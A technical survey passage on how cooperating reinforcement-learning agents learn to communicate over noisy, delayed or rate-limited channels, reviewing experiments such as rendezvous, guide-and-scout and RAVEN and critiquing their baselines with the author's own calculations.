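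Noise takes away the coordinator's information. Suppose that in the small example only agent 1 sees the shared bit and sends it to agent 2 over a binary symmetric channel. For any q strictly between 0 and 1, agent 1 can't be certain what agent 2 received. The agents then have no information in common, and an exact search has to compare all 256 pairs again. (If q is tiny, treating the bit as shared costs little in a single round.)

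The approach still applies formally to noisy links, and an earlier version of the model by Nayyar and colleagues included them. The signals each agent receives become part of its private information. If the agents have no information in common, the coordinator learns nothing during the task, so it must plan every prescription in advance. Its belief is then the probability distribution that its earlier prescriptions produce.

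Exact feedback solves this problem. If agent 1 always learns what came out of the channel, the output is common information even when it is wrong, and the coordinator can use it. But if the agents treat a message as shared when it might not be, their copies of the coordinator could receive different inputs and produce prescriptions that don't fit together. Nayyar and colleagues note that their results also fail if the shared memory loses some of its contents.

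### When agents can learn what to share

In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) use the coordinator to find out when agents can efficiently learn both how to act and what to communicate. At each step in their model, the agents automatically share some information, such as everything they observed up to the previous step. They can then choose to share more, which incurs a penalty, before they act. The aim is to maximise the total common reward minus the penalties.

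Liu and colleagues show that the problem can become intractable if any one of four conditions fails, even if the other three hold. The first condition is that automatic sharing makes the information structure quasi-classical. The other three keep it quasi-classical when the agents share more.

| Condition | Worst case without it |
|---|---|
| Automatic sharing makes the structure quasi-classical | PSPACE-hard |
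| Agents decide what to share using only common information | NP-hard |
| Agents neither use nor share past actions that had no effect on the state | NP-hard |
| The other agents' observations can distinguish any two beliefs about the state | PSPACE-hard |

Under two more assumptions, the algorithm finds a nearly optimal joint policy in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. First, the agents' joint observations must be informative enough that old information soon stops mattering, so the coordinator needs only a short recent history. Second, the agents must be able to find the best pair of prescriptions for a single step in polynomial time, even though this problem is NP-hard in general. The result holds for several patterns of automatic sharing, including a one-step delay. If the probabilities are unknown, the agents can learn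 a nearly optimal policy from a quasi-polynomial number of samples.

The algorithm adds certain past actions to the common information so that the coordinator's belief no longer depends on the agents' earlier policies. The algorithm can therefore plan backwards without trying every possible past policy. Liu and colleagues prove that the agents can convert the result into an equally good policy that doesn't need the added information.

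The tests used two standard problems, with 20 random seeds each. In Dectiger, two agents must avoid opening a door with a tiger behind it, and Grid3x3 is a small grid task. The agents automatically shared everything after a one-step delay, and they could share anything not yet shared immediately in exchange for a deduction from their reward. The table gives the average reward after these deductions.

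| Task | Delayed sharing only | Fee 0.1 | Fee 0.05 | Fee 0.01 | Everything shared for free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dectiger, 10 steps | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.51 | 3.69 | 3.87 |
| Grid3x3, 4 steps | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Grid3x3, 10 steps | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that communication helps and that lower fees lead to better results. The Dectiger figures support this, but the last Grid3x3 figure can't reflect the true value of sharing. Pynadath and Tambe's theorem implies that free sharing never lowers the best achievable reward, and because rewards are never negative, the best policy can't earn less in ten steps than in four. The algorithm must therefore have found a poor policy for that figure.

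The model also excludes channel noise. What an agent shares is a fixed function of its private information and its choice of what to send, so nothing can alter or delete it on the way. It becomes common information immediately, so the sender always knows that the others have it. One could model a noisy channel by treating its output as part of the receiver's private observation, but this would generally make the information structure non-classical, and the guarantees would no longer apply.

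The second condition in the table is restrictive even without noise. An agent may share its private information, but it can't use that information to decide whether to share. This rules out the simple scheme for dividing tasks in which agent 1 sends a warning only if it has task 1. Agents that need such rules, or have to use an unreliable link, are usually trained with methods that aren't guaranteed to find the best joint policy.

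## Agents that learn to signal through noise: two grid experiments

Mostaani and colleagues (2018) and Tung and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of agents by trial and error to find their own signals over noisy channels. The 2018 experiment used the rendezvous task, and in the 2021 experiment a guide directs a scout to a treasure. Both experiments are small and early, and nearly all previous work on agents that learn to communicate had assumed error-free links. Both groups conclude that agents do better if they learn signals and actions together than if they use a standard error-correcting code. How widely that conclusion applies depends on what they compared the learned signals with.

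### Learning to meet at the goal

The rendezvous agents use Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. A Q-table holds an estimate, for each situation and each available choice, of the discounted reward that will follow. Each agent has one table for moves, which takes into account its position and the last string it received, and a separate table for messages, which takes into account its position alone. After every step, the agent shifts the entry it has just used by 15% towards

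γ × (r + highest entry for the next situation),

where r is the reward and γ is 0.9. The strings have no meaning at the start. If a string tends to make the partner wait at the right moment, the rewards that follow gradually raise the sender's entry for that string.

With seven-bit messages, the move table has 16 × 128 × 5 = 10,240 entries and the message table has 2,048. To make sure agents try everything, the algorithm adds a bonus to choices they have rarely made in a given situation. Mostaani and colleagues chose the size of this bonus from three candidates based on the final reward, and averaged the results over 50 independent runs.

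In the baseline, each agent sends the four-bit number of its cell, protected by a cyclic code, in which moving the last bit of a code word to the front gives another code word. The seven-bit version is equivalent to the Hamming code, and the receiver likewise corrects errors by syndrome decoding. It then treats the decoded cell as its partner's true position. The agents still use Q-learning for their moves, but their tables have only 1,280 entries.

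The baseline does well at q = 0.05. At higher noise levels, the learned signals outperform it after enough episodes. At q = 0.2, the baseline gets worse as training goes on, while the learned signals continue to perform well. Mostaani and colleagues attribute the baseline's decline to noise accumulating in the observations.

Channel capacity explains most of this. Seven uses of the channel can carry about 5.0 bits at q = 0.05 but only 1.9 bits at q = 0.2, and the baseline sends 4 bits in both cases. The Hamming decoder gets the cell wrong about 4% of the time at q = 0.05 and 42% of the time at q = 0.2. At q = 0.2, the agents therefore spend much of their training learning to respond to positions their partner was not in. The learned scheme can adapt by making fewer distinctions.

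A design that handles compression and error correction separately, as in Shannon's separation theorem, would also adapt, by compressing the message to a rate the channel can carry. The baseline skips this step. The experiment is therefore good evidence for choosing what to say with the task and the channel in mind, but weak evidence against standard error-correcting codes.

### What the learned signals preserve

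Mostaani and colleagues measured the mutual information between an agent's position and its message. With six-bit messages and no noise, it was almost 30% below the entropy of the position. Six bits allow 64 different strings, more than enough to name all 16 cells. If each of the 15 starting cells got a random string, chance matches would lose only about 5% of the information, so the agents must have used the same string for different cells for some other reason.

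The amount of compression also makes sense for the task. A starting position carries 3.9 bits, and 30% less is about 2.7 bits, close to the 2.5 bits an agent needs to report its distance from the goal. This comparison is rough because agents visit some cells more often than others during an episode. The compression gets stronger with more noise or shorter messages, but some of it is unavoidable with two-bit messages because there are only four possible messages.

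In one trained policy with four-bit messages and q = 0.05, three pairs of cells each share a message: the two cells next to the goal, two cells that are two moves away from it, and two cells near the opposite edge that are four and five moves away. An agent can act in much the same way whichever cell of a pair its partner is in.

The same policy shows unequal error protection, which means it guards more strongly against harmful confusions between messages than against harmless ones. At q = 0.05, noise turns 0000 into 0001 with probability 4.3%, but into 1111 with probability only 0.0006%. Agents can therefore use similar strings for cells that call for similar responses and very different strings for cells that the partner must not confuse. Mostaani and colleagues report that the learned strings follow this pattern, and explain that an agent particularly needs to know whether its partner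 is close to the goal. Their evidence is a single sample policy, and they do not report how consistently the pattern appears across runs.

Borade, Nakiboğlu and Zheng (2008), in *Unequal Error Protection*, distinguish between protecting certain bits and protecting certain messages. A packet header is a set of important bits that accompanies every message. An emergency alert is an important message, and it can fail in two ways. In a missed detection, the sender transmits the alert but the receiver decodes something else. In a false alarm, the receiver decodes an alert that nobody sent.

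Suppose the alert in the rendezvous is a signal for a waiting agent to enter the goal now. If the agent misses it, its partner enters alone, and they earn 1 instead of 3. If the agent acts on a false alarm while its partner still needs k more moves, they earn 1 instead of 3 × 0.9ᵏ. The loss is 2 for a missed detection, 1.7 for a false alarm when the partner is one move behind, and about 1 when it is four moves behind. A code for this task should therefore guard most strongly against missed detections, although false alarms have more chances to occur if the wait is long.

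Protecting a message is easier than protecting a bit. Borade and colleagues prove that at rates close to capacity, and without feedback, not even one bit can have an error probability that falls exponentially with block length, but a special message can. Intuitively, a bit divides the code words into two halves, and protecting it would require keeping every word in one half far from every word in the other. A special message needs only one code word that stands out. These theorems concern long blocks, so we can't use them to predict how well a four-bit code can do, but they support the approach the agents found, which is to make a few critical messages distinctive.

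### How much agents can earn without messages

Tung and colleagues object that the rendezvous agents would have scored higher if they had trained independently, without communication. They say this "can be shown" but give no calculation. Mostaani and colleagues did not include agents without messages as a control, and they present the rewards as curves rather than numbers.

The rules of the task are simple enough to calculate what various strategies would earn. The calculations below are not from either paper. They count an arrival on move d as 0.9ᵈ, in line with the formula that the agents maximise. (Leaving the first move undiscounted, as in the earlier figure of 1.77 for entering on the sixth step, would raise every result by a ninth.)

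If each agent walks straight to the goal, they arrive together only when they started at the same distance, which happens in 19% of episodes, and their average reward is 1.06. Agents with a shared clock can always enter together on move 6, which earns 1.59. Entering on move 5 earns slightly more, 1.62, because only an agent that started in the far corner is late. If both agents always knew both positions, they would enter together as soon as the farther one could, for an average of 1.99.

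Agents that coordinate only by counting steps can therefore earn about four fifths of the highest possible reward. This supports the objection as a criticism of the task, since messages can add at most 0.37 to what such agents earn. But the policies in the experiment had no memory, so the agents could not count steps. An agent beside the goal, seeing the same string, would do the same thing on move 2 as on move 5. For these agents, walking straight into the goal is the fairer comparison.

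Under the same restrictions, a simple signal works much better than the clock. An agent sends 1 if it is at most two moves from the goal and 0 otherwise. It walks until it is next to the goal, then enters if the last message it received was 1 and waits if it was 0. An agent that was two moves away on the previous step is now one move away, so over a perfect link both agents get their first usable 1 on the same step and enter together. The one-step delay matters only if both start next to the goal.

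An agent can send this bit seven times over the channel, and its partner can take a majority vote. At q = 0.2, the vote is wrong 3.3% of the time.

| Strategy | What the agents need | Average reward (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | Nothing | 1.06 |
| Enter on move 5 | Shared clock | 1.62 |
| Seven copies of one bit, q = 0.2 | Noisy link | 1.85 |
| Seven copies of one bit, q = 0.05 | Noisy link | 1.98 |
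| Both positions always known | Perfect link without delay | 1.99 |

The two rows for the one-bit signal assume that agents act on the first step, before any message has arrived, as if they had received a 0. Mostaani and colleagues instead begin each episode with a random received string. A random start would lower the figure for q = 0.2 to about 1.72, still more than the clock can yield.

Messages are therefore useful in this task, even at high noise and without memory. If the learned agents did score lower than agents without messages, they failed to find a good signal that the channel allowed. The one-bit rule uses the most basic error-correcting code. It works because of which bit it sends, and choosing that bit depends on knowing how the agents will act.

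*Task-Based Information Compression for Multi-Agent Communication Problems with Channel Rate Constraints* (Mostaani, Vu and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up, includes the missing comparisons. It uses an eight-by-eight grid, a reward of 10 for arriving together, and an error-free link that carries two bits per step. One benchmark is a hand-written strategy without messages, in which each agent waits next to the goal until the other is sure to be there.

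The follow-up's new method, SAIC, works in three stages. First, a central learner with access to both positions calculates how much reward each situation is worth. The method then sorts an agent's possible positions into four groups of similar value, one for each two-bit message. Finally, the agents learn to move using these fixed messages. SAIC comes within 1% of the reward of a central controller that sees everything. Agents that learn messages and moves together, as in the 2018 experiment, fall 20% to 30% short, as do agents that use conventional compression.

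By a calculation similar to the one above, agents with a shared clock and no messages would reach about 70% of the optimum on this grid. Joint learning with two error-free bits per step therefore did only a little, or at best moderately, better than a clock would. Mostaani and colleagues say that efficient communication can raise the reward up to sixfold, but they are comparing it with agents that neither communicate nor have another way to synchronise. Compared with agents that share a clock, perfect information raises the reward by less than half.

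At the very low rate of one bit per step, joint learning earns about 20% more than SAIC, because two groups are too coarse for the approximation behind SAIC. SAIC's theoretical guarantee is also loose, and the measured result is much better. The guarantee is that the gap to the central controller is less than 2ε/(1 − γ)², where ε measures how much the values within a group can differ. At γ = 0.9 this is 200ε, so a difference of 0.05 allows a loss of 10, the full reward for success.

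### A guide and a scout

Tung and colleagues chose a task in which one agent can't do anything useful without messages. The guide sees the positions of the scout and the treasure but can't move. The scout can move but sees only the channel's output. It can move one or two cells in any of eight directions, so it has 16 possible moves. Both agents receive a reward of 10 when the scout reaches the treasure and −1 for every other step. In some tests, the scout lands in a random neighbouring cell 5% of the time.

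The guide could use the channel 7 or 10 times per step. Tung and colleagues tested a binary symmetric channel, a Gaussian channel and a channel with bursts of stronger noise. Each agent trained a small neural network for 500,000 episodes and treated the other agent as part of its environment. For binary signals, both networks estimated Q-values, as in the rendezvous but without a table. For signals that could be any real numbers within a power limit, the guide instead used DDPG, which adjusts a continuous output in the direction that increases the estimated reward.

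For the baseline, a single agent learned to find the treasure with a perfect view of the grid. Tung and colleagues then sent its chosen moves through the noisy channel. Sixteen moves take four bits, which is the message length of the (7,4) Hamming code. In one version they assigned code words to moves at random, and in another they assigned neighbouring code words to similar moves by hand.

The agents that trained together reached the treasure in fewer steps than either version of the baseline on all three channels. With binary signals, their advantage was larger on the channel with noise bursts than on the Gaussian one. The hand-made assignment helped the baseline somewhat, which suggests that part of the advantage comes from making errors harmless rather than preventing them. For example, in an episode at q = 0.2, noise flipped two of the seven bits, and the scout moved one cell diagonally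 when the best move was two cells straight, but it still got closer to the treasure.

The Hamming code assigns exactly 8 of the 128 possible received strings to each of the 16 moves. The learned code also differs in that it assigns many more strings to some moves than to others, which makes noise less likely to disrupt the moves with more strings. This is again a form of unequal error protection, applied to commands instead of positions.

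Errors do relatively little harm here because the guide sees every move the scout makes and can base its next command on the scout's actual position. An occasional wrong move adds a step or two, so a code that is often slightly wrong can be better than one that is either right or wildly wrong.

### A stronger baseline

For comparison, Tung and colleagues also calculated the shortest path to the treasure and sent each move with the same Hamming code. On the binary symmetric channel, this scheme outperformed both the jointly trained agents and the separately trained ones. Tung and colleagues attribute the gap to the limits of their neural networks and the difficulty of learning in a noisy environment.

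On this channel, the best scheme in the experiment was a separate design. Joint training beat a separate design whose agent had not fully learned the grid. That result is relevant to an engineer who has to train both parts anyway, but it doesn't show that joint design outperforms separate design when each is done well. The best possible joint policy must do at least as well as the shortest path with a Hamming code, because the guide and the scout could adopt that scheme. The experiment shows only that joint training didn't find a policy that good.

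The Hamming baseline could also be better. At q = 0.2, seven channel uses carry 1.9 bits, but choosing among 16 moves takes four. A separate design could adjust the amount of information to the channel by restricting the scout to a few well-chosen moves and using the spare bits for protection. As in the rendezvous experiment, the comparison does not include a design of this kind.

On the Gaussian channel, agents with real-valued signals did better than all the other schemes that Tung and colleagues considered. The learned scheme could use more signal levels than the Hamming code, which sends only two. The result shows the value of using the channel's full range, and learning was a practical way to do so.

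### Why capacity was a poor guide to the reward

The results with real-valued signals give Tung and colleagues a further reason to doubt that capacity is the right measure for these tasks. When signal and noise are equally strong, a message that uses the channel seven times can carry 3.5 bits if the signals are unrestricted and about 3.4 if they are binary. At the highest signal strength in the experiment, the figures are about 27 and 7 bits. If capacity were the right measure, real-valued signals should help most when the signal is strong, but in the experiment they helped most when it was weak.

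A plausible explanation is that capacity describes long codes that make errors rare, while the guide has to convey one move in seven uses of the channel and can't avoid errors. With real-valued signals, it can give similar moves similar signals, so that a small disturbance produces a similar move, as in the uncoded transmission of a Gaussian number. This helps most when disturbances are common.

However, the two kinds of agents trained with different algorithms. The guide with binary signals had to choose among 128 strings and was slow to learn a good arrangement of them, while the guide with real-valued signals could improve its output in small steps. Some of the difference in reward may therefore reflect how easy each type of signal is to learn.

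Lengthening the message from 7 to 10 channel uses reduced the number of steps, particularly for binary signals at low signal strength. This fits the same explanation, since extra uses help most when agents have too little room to protect their commands from noise.

### Coding without a task

Tung and colleagues also used their method for ordinary error correction. The sender gets a random message and transmits it once, and the receiver has to identify it. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the receiver assigns to the correct message. Neither agent knows how the channel works, so they have to learn a code from the rewards alone.

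They compared three learning algorithms with the Hamming code on a Gaussian channel. All three did better, by the following averages:

| Algorithm | Gain over Hamming code | Equivalent saving in signal power |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 1.24 dB | 25% |
| REINFORCE | 2.58 dB | 45% |
| Actor-critic | 3.70 dB | 57% |

REINFORCE makes a signal more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The actor-critic version first subtracts the average reward for that message, so the sender responds only to whether a signal did better or worse than usual. This makes the updates less erratic, and the actor-critic version trained fastest and produced the best code.

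These gains are impressive for agents that start with no model of the channel, but the task doesn't test whether agents can combine communication with action. Every message is equally important, and the only aim is to deliver it. A Hamming code with two signal levels is also not the best conventional scheme for a Gaussian channel. A decoder that corrects single bit errors must first round each received number to a bit, which discards information about how reliable that bit is. Conventional decoders that keep this information typically gain around 2 dB. The results of the three algorithms span almost 2.5 dB, which shows that a learned code's performance depends heavily on how the agents train.

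### What followed

In *Context-Aware Effective Communications*, Tung, Kobus and Gündüz describe the earlier learned schemes as basically joint source-channel coding with a quality measure derived from the task's expected reward. In the 2021 experiment, the scout knew neither its own position nor the treasure's, so the guide could only send it instructions. In the follow-up experiment, the scout knows where it is, both agents have memory, and the world is a continuous square 512 units wide. The guide can now send the treasure's location and improve the scout's estimate over many steps.

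The baseline in the sequel is a hand-built scheme for this task. While the scout is far from the treasure, the guide sends the difference between the treasure's position and the scout's, and the scout combines all the messages so far into an average estimate. Near the treasure, the scout switches to the single most likely grid point, and the guide amplifies its signal to make small remaining errors visible, so the same signal means different things in the two phases. The scheme borrows from Schalkwijk and Kailath's feedback method, and its failure probability falls extremely fast under a limit on average power.

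The learned agents failed to reach the treasure in time less often than agents using the hand-built scheme, at various noise levels and time limits. This is better evidence for joint learning than the 2021 comparison, because the baseline fits both the task and the channel. It still isn't a comparison with the best possible separate or joint scheme. The test limited the power of each individual signal, so Tung and colleagues had to scale down the hand-built signals, and the theoretical guarantee no longer applied. Training also failed to converge without an indicator that showed the scout when it was near the treasure.

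*Pragmatic Goal-Oriented Communications under Semantic-Effectiveness Channel Errors* (2024) returns to a smaller version of the treasure task, with four moves and two real numbers per message over a Gaussian channel. Other work from this line has moved from noise to limited rates. In Kobus and Gündüz (2026), in *Remote Action Generation*, a controller sees the rewards and directs actors that see only the state. The controller's policy is a probability distribution P over actions, and any sample from it will do. The actor's current guess at this policy, Q, provides a list of candidate actions, and the controller sends only the number of a suitable one. This takes roughly

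D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log₂ (P(a)/Q(a))

bits, plus a small overhead, whereas naming a specific action takes H(P) bits more. The actor learns from the actions it receives, so its guess improves and the messages get shorter. On average, the method needs a twelfth of the data that sending actions directly would take.

Designing the messages before the agents learn to use them, as SAIC does, has also worked in larger tasks. *RAVEN* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each sender four error-free symbols and chooses their meanings according to how they affect the receiver's decision. Suppose that in one context the receiver should go left if the sender is in situation A and right if it is in situation B, and that in another context the reverse is true. Averaged over contexts, the two situations look equally good for either move, so a method that groups situations by average value would merge them.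 RAVEN compares them within each context, so it keeps them separate. The receiver knows its context and can interpret the symbol accordingly.

In the version with a central teacher, RAVEN sorts the sender's situations into 12 types, checks all 611,501 ways to divide these into four groups, and fixes the best one before the receivers train. It earned a higher reward than five recent methods in seven of eight navigation settings. When Sun and colleagues removed the comparison within contexts, 83% of the gain from communication disappeared. But RAVEN and SAIC both assume that every symbol arrives intact, so neither shows how to arrange the symbols when noise can turn one into another.

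Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, make the controlled comparison that the grid experiments lack. They give a hand-designed sender and a learned sender the same two bits per decision, in simulated robot tasks where one agent must learn a hidden target from the other. How much the messages help depends on what the agents can sense through their physical contact. The table gives average success rates over 25 runs.

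| Task | No messages | Learned sender | Hand-designed sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial observer directs a ground vehicle | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| Two arms move a shared object | 49% | 56% | 94% |
| Two humanoids carry an object by fixed handles | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The humanoids can feel where their partner is going, so messages add nothing. The 0% for the ground vehicle overstates the value of messages, since a scripted vehicle without a link succeeds 24% of the time. In the two-arm task, results with the learned sender are statistically indistinguishable from results without messages, although the same number of bits is enough for near-perfect success. A different learning method reached 69%, so the size of the gap depends partly on the algorithm.

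When Chauhan and Bera then started the learning agents with a receiver that had already trained with the hand-designed sender, success rose from 56% to 86%. The agents could represent and maintain a good code but rarely discovered one from scratch. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the jointly trained guide and scout did worse than shortest paths sent with a Hamming code. It also suggests starting with a conventional code and letting training adapt it to the task.

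## Training methods for limited and lossy links

Learning agents often fail to discover a good code because neither side can improve alone. Suppose agent 1 observes a fair bit and agent 2 has to name it. Agent 1 sends the bit it observed with probability p and the opposite bit otherwise. Agent 2 repeats the bit it receives with probability r and says the opposite otherwise. Over a perfect link, they succeed with probability

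J = pr + (1 − p)(1 − r).

The derivative of J with respect to p is 2r − 1. If agent 2 starts by guessing, r is ½ and the derivative is zero, so changing agent 1's signals does not affect J. Likewise, agent 2 cannot improve J while agent 1 sends random bits. On a binary symmetric channel that flips each bit with probability q, the derivative is (1 − 2q)(2r − 1), so at q = 0.2 it is 40% smaller than on a noiseless channel, even after the agents have begun to agree.

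Random variation eventually pushes the pair towards one of two perfect codes, p = r = 1 or p = r = 0. Pairs that train separately can therefore end up with incompatible codes. Chauhan and Bera trained pairs on the ground-vehicle task, where each message stands for one of four sectors, and these pairs succeeded 98% of the time. Success fell to 14% when the sender from one pair worked with the receiver from another.

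Delay makes it even harder to tell which messages helped. Sun and colleagues tested MACC, a method that estimates how much each message contributed to the reward, on a link with a one-step delay. MACC credited each message to the action taken in the step when the agent sent it, although the message could only affect the next action. In a two-agent navigation task, MACC averaged −48, while agents without messages scored −19.

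### From rewards to gradients

The simplest training method, which the rendezvous agents used, treats a message as one more action and learns its value from the rewards that follow. This works on any channel, because the agent doesn't need to know what the channel does to the message. But the sender learns from the reward only how well things went, not how the message should have differed. There are about 10¹² possible 40-bit messages to try.

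Neural networks can learn faster from gradients, which show how a small change in each number would change the result. In 2016, Foerster and colleagues introduced DIAL, in which the receiver's network calculates how a slightly different message would have changed its estimate of future reward. Training passes this gradient back to the sender, which uses it to adjust its message. CommNet, which Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus published the same year, lets agents exchange averages of their networks' internal values. These are real numbers, so gradients pass through them directly.

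A digital link blocks the gradient. If the sender rounds 0.30 to 0.25 before transmission, it also rounds 0.31 to 0.25, so a small change has no effect. DIAL avoids this by sending noisy real numbers during training and rounding them to bits only afterwards. Another common method, the straight-through estimator, rounds the message but calculates the gradient as if it hadn't. This biases the gradient, so it can point in the wrong direction. If the channel also alters messages in an unknown way, its effect on the gradient is unknown too.

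### Making a digital channel look like additive noise

*Communication Learning via Backpropagation in Discrete Channels with Unknown Noise* (Freed, Sartoretti and colleagues, 2020) shows how to get unbiased gradients through a noisy discrete channel by using shared random bits. Suppose agent 1 sends a number z between 0 and 1 using one of M messages, and let δ = 1/M.

1. Both agents use a common seed to generate the same random offset ε between −δ/2 and δ/2.
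2. Agent 1 adds ε to z and sends the number of the nearest multiple of δ.
3. Agent 2 takes that multiple and subtracts ε.

With four messages, the spacing δ is 0.25. If z is 0.30 and the offset ε is 0.10, their sum is 0.40, which rounds to 0.50, the nearest multiple of δ. Agent 2 subtracts ε and estimates z as 0.40. Over all possible offsets, the error is uniformly distributed between −0.125 and 0.125 whatever the value of z, although the ends of the range need special treatment. The agents can therefore treat the link as one that adds independent noise to a real number. Raising z by 0.01 raises the average estimate by exactly 0.01, so the gradient passes through unchanged.

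This fails if the channel damages some messages more than others, because the error then depends on z. To fix this, Freed and colleagues have both agents also generate the same random relabelling of the messages. Agent 1 sends the new label, and agent 2 translates it back. If the channel alters the label, every wrong message is equally likely. The numbers represent angles on a circle, so no value lies at an end of the range. The error is then independent of z, even if neither agent knows the channel's error probabilities.

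In the earlier grid experiments, agents reduced the damage from noise by using similar strings for similar situations. The random relabelling makes this impossible within a single number, because one flipped bit can turn it into any other value. Agents can still protect information by repeating it in several numbers.

In the main test, each of two agents had to reach a goal on a ten-by-ten grid that only its partner could see. The agents had no memory and exchanged 40 bits per step, as ten four-bit numbers. The channel flipped 10% of zeros and 5% of ones, which damaged 27% of the numbers. Agents that learned messages as actions failed completely. Agents that used the randomised encoding learned the task, although more slowly and less well than without noise.

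This is good evidence that gradients help on a noisy channel, but Freed and colleagues did not compare the learned signals with an error-correcting code. Naming one of 100 cells takes 7 bits. A conventional code that encodes those 7 bits in 40 and corrects any seven flips would have a calculated success rate of about 99% in transmitting the goal, so a coded baseline would probably have come close to noise-free performance.

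In a second task, agents had to search for their goals and could see them only from nearby. Without noise, agents using the randomised encoding did better than agents that couldn't communicate. When the channel flipped 2% of zeros and 1% of ones, training became unstable and neither learning method made much progress. This much noise reduces the channel's capacity only slightly, so the difficulty must lie mainly in the learning.

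### A robot team with flipped bits

Seraj, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination*, tested a learned code on a small search task. Two robots search a five-by-five grid for prey, each seeing only its own cell. A third robot has to capture the prey but sees nothing. The robots exchange 16-bit messages, and they trained with the same kind of random bit flips as in the test.

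At a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.24 decibels, the team did 4.57% worse than over a perfect link. Only about 2% of bits flip at this ratio, according to the paper's formula. Below 0 decibels, where noise is stronger than the signal, the results levelled off near 20 steps per capture, about as many as an earlier version of the system needed without any messages.

The learned signals seem to have failed well before the channel became unusable. At −3 decibels, about 16% of bits flip. A well-known 16-bit code distinguishes 32 messages and corrects any three flips, so by calculation the robots could use it to communicate the prey's cell correctly at least 76% of the time. They could also repeat the message at every step. Seraj and colleagues did not test such a code.

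The robots did much worse when the noise depended on the distance between them. Seraj and colleagues attribute this to the changing noise level. But their formula also makes the channel noisier on average, since it lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by 4.8 decibels at a distance of three cells, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Lost messages and unfamiliar channels

Agents may also meet a pattern of losses that they never saw in training. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) proposes training with a rough model of the link, which labels each message as intact or lost. The method, CC-MADDPG, then adds two terms to the common reward:

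r + α Σ I(intact message; action) − β Σ I(lost message; action).

The first sum rewards an agent for acting on messages that arrive, and the second penalises any correlation between its actions and messages that are lost. Neural networks estimate the mutual information in both sums.

In most tests, the agents trained with a random 20% of messages missing. They were then tested on links that switch between good and bad states or whose losses depend on the distance between agents. The table gives average scores in a pursuit game.

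| Training method | No losses | Heaviest distance-based losses |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 5.2 | 71.2 |
| Messages, trained without losses | 75.9 | 1.5 |
| Messages, trained with 20% random losses | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| CC-MADDPG, trained with 20% random losses | 134.7 | 138.0 |

Training with some losses clearly prevents the collapse in the second row, even though the test losses follow a different pattern. The added benefit of CC-MADDPG is less clear. The link can't affect agents that don't exchange messages, yet their score rises from 5.2 to 71.2, so something else must have changed between the tests. The scores also vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 90 for CC-MADDPG.

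If a score stays the same when most messages are lost, the agents may have learned to manage without messages, so the score doesn't prove that their code is robust. In another of the tasks, CC-MADDPG scored −8.8 under the heaviest losses, slightly worse than the −7.8 scored by agents without messages.

Training on the exact pattern of losses helped further. In a task where agents spread out to cover several targets, it raised the score under medium losses from −127.6 to −98.0. CC-MADDPG scored only −129.4 on a perfect link. A better link can't lower the best achievable reward, so the agents on the perfect link must have been far from optimal.

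Sun and colleagues tested RAVEN's trained agents with message losses that were absent from training. Losing 30% of messages lowered the average score only from −9.78 to −9.88. However, each agent's target stayed the same for all 25 steps, and the receiver kept the last symbol that arrived. If losses are independent, the first symbol arrives less than half a step late on average. Sending a single symbol at the start of the episode gave almost the same score, −9.84, so this was an easy test of robustness. The researchers did not test altered symbols, which would mislead the receiver rather than just delay the information.

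### Smaller messages

Many learned systems use the same internal values to choose an agent's action and to form its message, so shrinking the message also limits what the agent can consider when it acts. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. Its system, SLIM, makes a short message from the agent's observation and passes the full internal description directly to the part that chooses actions. Agents can also store past messages.

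They define a common budget for different systems as

σ × k × d ≤ β,

where σ is the share of the team that receives each message, k is the number of exchanges per step and d is the number of real values per message. They retrained every system at seven budgets from 1 to 64. At the largest budget, SLIM got cars through a simulated junction without a collision in 99.3% of episodes on the easy setting, compared with 85.8% for the next best system. It lost little as the budget shrank, while most of the others got much worse.

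This shows the advantage of separating messages from decisions, but even the smallest budget allowed many bits. A single 32-bit number can distinguish more than four billion situations. Canesse and colleagues acknowledge that their budget doesn't account for rounding or message loss. They also tested neither agents without messages nor hand-made codes.

Pina and colleagues compress messages of ten numbers with a method from image and audio processing, which describes the numbers as a sum of waves and drops some of the waves. At 40% compression, six numbers remain. The agents trained with this compression and performed worse as it increased. In one battle simulation, they still did much better with compressed messages than with none. The experiment doesn't test random noise, because the channel, which the paper calls lossy, never flips a bit or loses a message.

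Their system, MARC, also trains each agent to predict its next observation from past messages and observations, on the idea that messages that improve the prediction must be informative. In a hunting task with large penalties for attacking alone, agents succeeded with MARC but failed without messages. But information that helps to predict an observation may have no effect on the best action. Chauhan and Bera prove that the ideal message depends on how much better or worse it makes each of the receiver's actions. In their calculations, codes designed to reconstruct the state lost 47% of the value of communication at the same bit rate, and needed about twice the rate to recover that loss.

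### Choosing symbols by their effect on decisions

SAIC, by Mostaani and co-authors, groups an agent's positions by expected reward. Their later method, ABSA, groups observations for which a central controller would choose the same action. Both treat compression as a rate-distortion problem in which the distortion is lost reward. Sun and colleagues describe ABSA as a forerunner of their own method.

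RAVEN applies this idea separately to each context the receiver might be in, so that opposite preferences don't cancel out. Sun and colleagues tested it in the navigation task, where each of two agents is given its partner's target but not its own. The table gives average scores over ten training runs. All the methods used the same teacher, a network given full information about the task.

| Method | Average score |
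|---|---|
| No messages | −19.27 |
| Four symbols, sender learns their meaning by gradient | −14.49 |
| Four symbols, RAVEN fixes their meaning in advance | −9.45 |
| Teacher with full information | −8.52 |

RAVEN closes 91% of the gap between no messages and the teacher, whereas the learned symbols close 44%. If the sender kept learning together with the receivers after RAVEN had set up its code, the score fell to −14.57. Gradient training can therefore damage a good code as well as fail to find one. (In Chauhan and Bera's two-arm task, by contrast, agents that started with a receiver trained on a good code mostly kept it.)

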